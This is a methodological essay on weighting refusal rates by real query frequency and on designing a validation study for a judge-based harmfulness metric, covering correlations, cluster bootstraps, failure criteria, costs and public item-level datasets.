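Yu and colleagues suggest a first correction. A refusal rate treats every category of request as equally common, so they multiply the failure rate by how often people actually make such requests:

$$\text{expected frequency}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{share of real queries}$$

The table applies this formula to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, with the shares taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations. (The paper's own results for the last two rows do not follow from its formula, so the values here are recalculated.)

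| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected unrefused requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 in 91,000 queries |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 queries |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1 in 650 queries |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1 in 110 queries |

The model refused violence prompts least often, but unrefused requests for sexual content should be about six times as common as unrefused requests involving violence. Self-harm and sexual content differ about sevenfold in failure rate and about 800-fold in expected frequency. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as the benchmark's prompts, though the scaffolding results give some reason to doubt this. It also counts a crude story and practical help with an attack as equally bad.

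In their demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues combine failure rates with estimates of severity and of how many people use each product. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger burden is not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is less safe to talk to, since the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A regulator might reasonably use the burden estimates to decide where to look first, while a parent choosing between the two models would learn more from the failure rates.

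The estimate of burden depends on rough inputs, including an assumption about how often teenagers ask chatbots for this kind of advice. It is not based on any records of what happened to those teenagers afterwards.

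## Planning a validation study for a new safety metric

Suppose a company is choosing a language model for a homework assistant. One of its researchers has written a harmfulness metric, in which a language-model judge rates from 0 to 1 how much practical help each response gives towards a harmful goal. She wants to know whether the company can rely on the average rating to compare models from different developers.

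### The claim and the predictions

She starts by writing down the claim that, among models the company might buy, a lower average score means the model gives less practical help to people who make harmful requests. She intends to use the metric to choose between finished models. Flagging individual responses or showing that a training method works would need other evidence. Following Kane, she also looks for the weakest assumption, which is probably that the judge's scores depend on how much an answer helps rather than on how it sounds.

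Next, the researcher makes the predictions. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues for the kind of theory that Cronbach and Meehl wanted, and a very small one is enough here. The researcher subtracts harmfulness from 1 to get harmlessness, which keeps the signs simple.

| Scores correlated across models | Prediction | Reason |
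|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness from the new metric, and from specialists | Above 0.5 | Both should measure the same trait |
| Harmlessness from the new metric, and from a simple program | Above 0.3 | The program is a cruder measure of the trait |
| Harmlessness and refusal | 0.3 to 0.7 | A refusal gives no help, but neither does a harmless partial answer |
| Harmlessness and clarity of writing | −0.3 to 0.3 | Clear writing can be safe or dangerous |

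The study includes clarity because it is a rival explanation for the judge's scores. If the judge rates well-written answers as more harmful regardless of their content, the last prediction should fail.

### Three traits and three dissimilar methods

The three traits are harmlessness, refusal and clarity, and each method measures all of them:

| | Language-model judge | Specialists | Program with fixed rules |
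|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The new metric | Rate the practical help after checking whether the answer is correct | Counts how many items on a prepared checklist the answer contains |
| Refusal | A separate question to the same judge | Decide whether the model declined | Searches for refusal phrases |
| Clarity | Another separate question | Rate the writing | Applies a readability formula |

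The program will make many mistakes, but a polite tone cannot change its checklist results. A second language model would probably be more accurate, but it might share the first one's biases. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated evaluation resources and found that scoring by language models is becoming more common. Wang asks whether more evaluations provide more independent evidence or just reproduce the models' preferences and blind spots.

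The researcher sends 120 harmful requests, some direct and some inside jailbreak prompts, to 40 models from 16 developers. All three methods score the same responses, so a disagreement between methods cannot come from scoring different responses. For the multitrait-multimethod matrix, she randomly assigns 40 requests to each trait, so that one unusually bad answer affects a model's scores for only one trait.

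### Repeated runs and edited responses

She sends every request twice and gives the judge two differently worded versions of its instructions. The second run shows how much a model's average changes by chance, and the second wording shows how much the ratings depend on the instructions. Rerunning the judge with the same instructions measures only the randomness in its output, as Zhu points out, so it would not be a substitute for new wording.

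The second run also corrects a bias in the design. Because all the methods score the same responses, chance features of those responses raise the correlations between measures of the same trait, but not between measures of different traits. The specialists score only the first run, so the researcher can correlate their scores with the metric's scores for the second. If this correlation is much lower than the one within the first run, much of the original agreement came from the particular responses and not from differences between the models.

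Reliability figures for judges are easy to misread. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) also varies the prompt, and treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to be a judge. Zhu objects that this figure also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. In his simulations, judges with the same 4.72% error rate had an average internal consistency from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how varied the responses were.

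The researcher therefore reports how often the judge disagrees with the specialists, in which direction and on which requests. The pattern of disagreements can also show her what to fix. In Zhu's data, 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

Finally, she adds 200 edited responses, some with an extra apology or padding and others without a crucial detail.

### Correlating across models or across responses

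The researcher can compare the metric's ratings with the specialists' in two ways. She can average each model's ratings and correlate the averages across models, or she can correlate the ratings of individual responses from one model. The results can be completely different, as in this invented example of harmfulness ratings for three models with three responses each.

| | Specialists | Metric X | Metric Y |
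|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.25, 0.10, 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.45 |
| Model C | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.65, 0.50, 0.65 |
| **Correlation with specialists:** | | | |
| Within each model | | 1 | 0 |
| Across the three averages | | −1 | 1 |
| All nine responses pooled | | −0.60 | 0.82 |

Metric X ranks each model's responses correctly but ranks the models in reverse order. This could happen if the most harmful model is also the most courteous and the judge scores courteous responses as less harmful. Metric Y gets every model's average right but does not distinguish a model's worse responses from its better ones. It may be measuring a writing style that happens to be common among safer models.

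Pooling all the responses hides both problems. Metric Y's pooled correlation of 0.82 would look like good evidence that the metric can flag harmful responses, but it can't.

The right level of analysis depends on the claim. A company choosing a model needs the correlation across models, while one filtering responses needs the correlation within each model it uses. Here the claim is about models, but the researcher also asks the specialists to rate all three traits on every first-run response from four of the models. If the metric works across models but not within any of these four, she should suspect that it is measuring a difference in style.

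The within-model figures are more precise because there are more responses than models. With 120 responses, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.78. But this correlation applies only to the model that wrote the responses, and the interval assumes the requests are a random sample of those that matter. Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do* describes a 2026 report by the US standards institute NIST that similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its "generalized accuracy".

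### The shortage of independent models

A psychologist can recruit hundreds of people to validate a test, but an AI evaluator may have only 20 models. To find the interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ models, she first converts it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \qquad\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.70$ and $n = 20$, $z$ is 0.867 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{17}$, or 0.243. The interval on the new scale is $0.867 \pm 1.96 \times 0.243$, which is 0.39 to 1.34. Converting both ends back to correlations gives 0.37 to 0.87. The true correlation could therefore be weak or very strong.

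This calculation assumes that the models are independent, but models from one developer share training data, safety policies and often a writing style. Suppose each developer has $k$ models in the panel, and models from the same developer correlate at $\rho_x$ on one metric and $\rho_y$ on the other. A rough estimate of the number of independent models that would be equally informative is

$$n_\text{eff}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

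This table assumes that both correlations are 0.7 wherever developers have more than one model:

| Panel | Equivalent number of independent models | 95% interval for r = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 models, 20 developers | 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 20 models, 5 developers | 8 | 0.00 to 0.94 |
| 40 models, 16 developers | 23 | 0.40 to 0.86 |
| 100 models, 100 developers | 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

With twenty models from five developers, researchers can barely distinguish a correlation of 0.70 from zero. Adding a model from a new developer provides more information than adding another size of a model already in the panel.

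In the real study, the researcher does not have to guess the value of $\rho$. She can use a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 16 developers at random from the 16 in the panel, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include all the models from each developer drawn, and recalculate every correlation.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

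The same draws give an interval for the difference between two correlations, which the matrix comparisons need. The method works badly with very few developers because there are few different combinations to draw, only 126 with five developers.

She also has to decide what to resample. Desai and colleagues resampled their 31 model families, but these come from only 15 developers, and six of the families are OpenAI's. If OpenAI's models have similar safety training, resampling families will make the intervals too narrow. Resampling developers is more cautious, although it still misses some connections, such as one developer training a model on another's output.

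Jiang and colleagues note that AI benchmarks typically have far more items than tests for people do. Adding requests to a benchmark makes each model's average score more precise, but it does not make up for having too few models.

### Setting the failure criteria

Before anyone scores the responses, the researcher writes down what would count as failure and gives the document to a colleague. There are three criteria:

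- **Agreement.** The correlation between the metric's harmlessness scores and the specialists' must be at least 0.5. The metric passes if the whole 95% interval is above 0.5 and fails if the whole interval is below it. Anything else is undecided.
- **Distinctness.** This correlation must also be higher than the correlation between harmlessness and either of the other traits as scored by the same judge. The metric passes if the interval for each difference is above zero and fails if either interval is below zero.
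- **Edits.** An added apology or padding may change the average rating by no more than 0.02, and deleting a crucial detail must lower it by at least 0.20.

The threshold of 0.5 is easier to judge once she translates it into decisions. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, the chance that the metric and the specialists put two randomly chosen models in the same order is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

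At $r = 0.5$ this is 67%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It rises to 75% at 0.7 and 86% at 0.9. The researcher's threshold is therefore lenient, and a company with more at stake might want a higher one.

Even so, the study may not settle the question. With the equivalent of 23 independent models, the metric passes only if the observed correlation is above about 0.76 and fails only if it is below about 0.11, and any result in between is undecided. With 100 independent models, the undecided range would shrink to between 0.34 and 0.63. Working this out in advance is better because the researcher can still add developers or make a more modest claim, whereas after seeing a correlation of 0.60 she might be tempted to call it a pass.

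### Saturated benchmarks and results that expire

If almost every model gets the same score, there is little variation left for a correlation to measure. Suppose true harmfulness has a standard deviation of 0.10 across the panel, and chance variation in a single response has a standard deviation of 0.35. With 80 independent responses per model, the reliability of the averages is

$$\frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2+0.35^2/80}=0.87$$

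If every model in the panel has strong safety training, the standard deviation across models might be only 0.03. Reliability then falls to 0.37, even though the judge and the requests have not changed. Two otherwise perfect metrics, each applied to its own set of responses, would correlate at only 0.37, so a low correlation in a narrow panel is weak evidence against a metric.

Well-known benchmarks have this problem too. Stanford AIMS Lab marks *XSTest* as saturated on its page for the benchmark, which has 36,450 scored responses from 81 models. Harder requests do not always help, because a test can also be too hard to separate models. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates benchmarks separately on how well they discriminate between models and how far they are from saturation. Of its 11 top-ranked benchmarks, ZeroBench has the best score for avoiding saturation (0.87) and the worst for discrimination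 (0.52).

The researcher should run a small pilot and keep the requests on which the candidate models differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make the same point using item response theory, in which the most useful items are close to the level of interest and separate models above it from models below it.

She could also widen the range by adding a few models with no safety training. This would almost certainly raise the correlation, but perhaps only because any metric can separate those models from the rest. The company would never buy them, so she should also report the result without them.

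A validation result also goes out of date. The researcher records the models, the judge's version and the requests, and plans to check the metric again in three situations:

- The judge changes. She can rescore the stored responses and compare the new ratings with the specialists' existing ones, which costs very little.
- New models score outside the range of the original panel.
- Models start to respond in a different way, as when partial answers replaced many flat refusals. The old responses are no help here, and specialists have to label new ones.

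Findings do not necessarily expire quickly, since most of those by Desai and colleagues held for both older and newer models.

### Cost and public data

Specialists account for most of the cost. The first run produces 4,800 responses (40 models times 120 requests), and two specialists rate each one on its assigned trait. At three minutes per rating, this takes 480 hours. Rating the other two traits for the four selected models adds 96 hours. At an assumed $75 an hour, the 576 hours cost $43,200. The judge answers three questions about each of 9,600 responses under two sets of instructions, which takes 57,600 calls. At an assumed one cent per call, the judge costs $576.

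A pilot on public data could reveal a bad metric before the company spends this money. The pilot needs item-level data, with a separate record for each model on each request. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that nobody can assess claims of validity without such records and that publishing them should be standard practice.

The largest collection of this kind here is the Measurement Data Bank. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *measurement db*, it has 92.1 million responses from 781 "AI subjects" on 270 benchmarks, 42 of which concern safety. Several entries would suit a pilot:

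| Entry | What it offers |
|---|---|
| HELM's HarmBench, XSTest, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team | 81 subjects on each benchmark, for correlations across models |
| JailbreakBench | Responses from 10 subjects, with the decisions of different judges kept separate |
| Do-Not-Answer | Labels for both harmfulness and type of response, for six models |

The number of subjects can be misleading. In one entry on attacks against email assistants, each of the 23 subjects is a combination of a model, a defence and a phase of the experiment, so they are far from independent. Many of the models are also old. Among subjects with a known release date, 274 are from 2024 and only 68 are from 2026. The OpenAI model with the most data is GPT-3.5.

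Desai and colleagues have also published their responses and scores. Collecting them took about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $3,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. The researchers suggest that the developer of a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and repeat their analyses at fairly low cost. Ai2 has released the data and code for BenchMIRT.

Anyone who reuses such data needs to check how the original researchers collected it. Desai and colleagues limited responses on refusal benchmarks to 200 tokens, or about 150 words. That is usually enough to show whether a model refused, but it could cut off the most harmful part of a long answer, so these responses would be a poor test of a harmfulness metric. On benchmarks with objectively correct answers, they also counted refusals as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on WMDP, the test of dangerous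 knowledge, so its low score is weak evidence of what it knows.

### From results to a decision

Different patterns of results support different claims:

| Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| The metric agrees only with an older metric that uses the same judge | It can stand in for the older metric, including its faults |
| Different traits scored by the same judge correlate more than the same trait scored by different methods | None about harmfulness, because the scores depend too much on the judge |
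| Agreement with specialists is high across models but low within them | It can compare models like those tested, but not flag responses |
| Agreement is high within models but low across them | It can rank one model's responses, but not compare models |
| The metric passes the matrix comparisons, but an apology changes its ratings | It can compare models that differ by more than the apology effect |
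| Agreement disappears after adjusting for capability | It may help a buyer choose a model, but cannot show that a training method improved safety |
| The interval includes both useful and useless values | None yet |
| The metric meets every criterion | A lower score means less help with harm, for similar models and requests |

Suppose the new metric's harmlessness scores correlate at 0.78 with the specialists' scores, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.90, which meets the first criterion. The judge's scores for harmlessness and refusal correlate at 0.58. The difference between the two correlations is 0.20, but its interval of −0.05 to 0.43 includes zero, so the study doesn't settle whether the harmlessness scores measure something distinct from refusal. Deleting a crucial detail lowers the rating by 0.31, as it should, but adding an apology also lowers it by 0.06, which is three times the limit.

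The metric has failed one of its criteria, so the company cannot use it as planned, but it can still use the metric to compare models whose scores differ widely. If one model always apologised and another never did, the apologies would create a gap of about 0.06, so a model that scores 0.12 for harmfulness is probably safer than one that scores 0.27. If the scores are 0.12 and 0.16, the company should ask specialists to read the responses before it chooses. It also should not cite the same judge's refusal scores as independent support, because the study has not shown that the judge can distinguish harmfulness from refusal.
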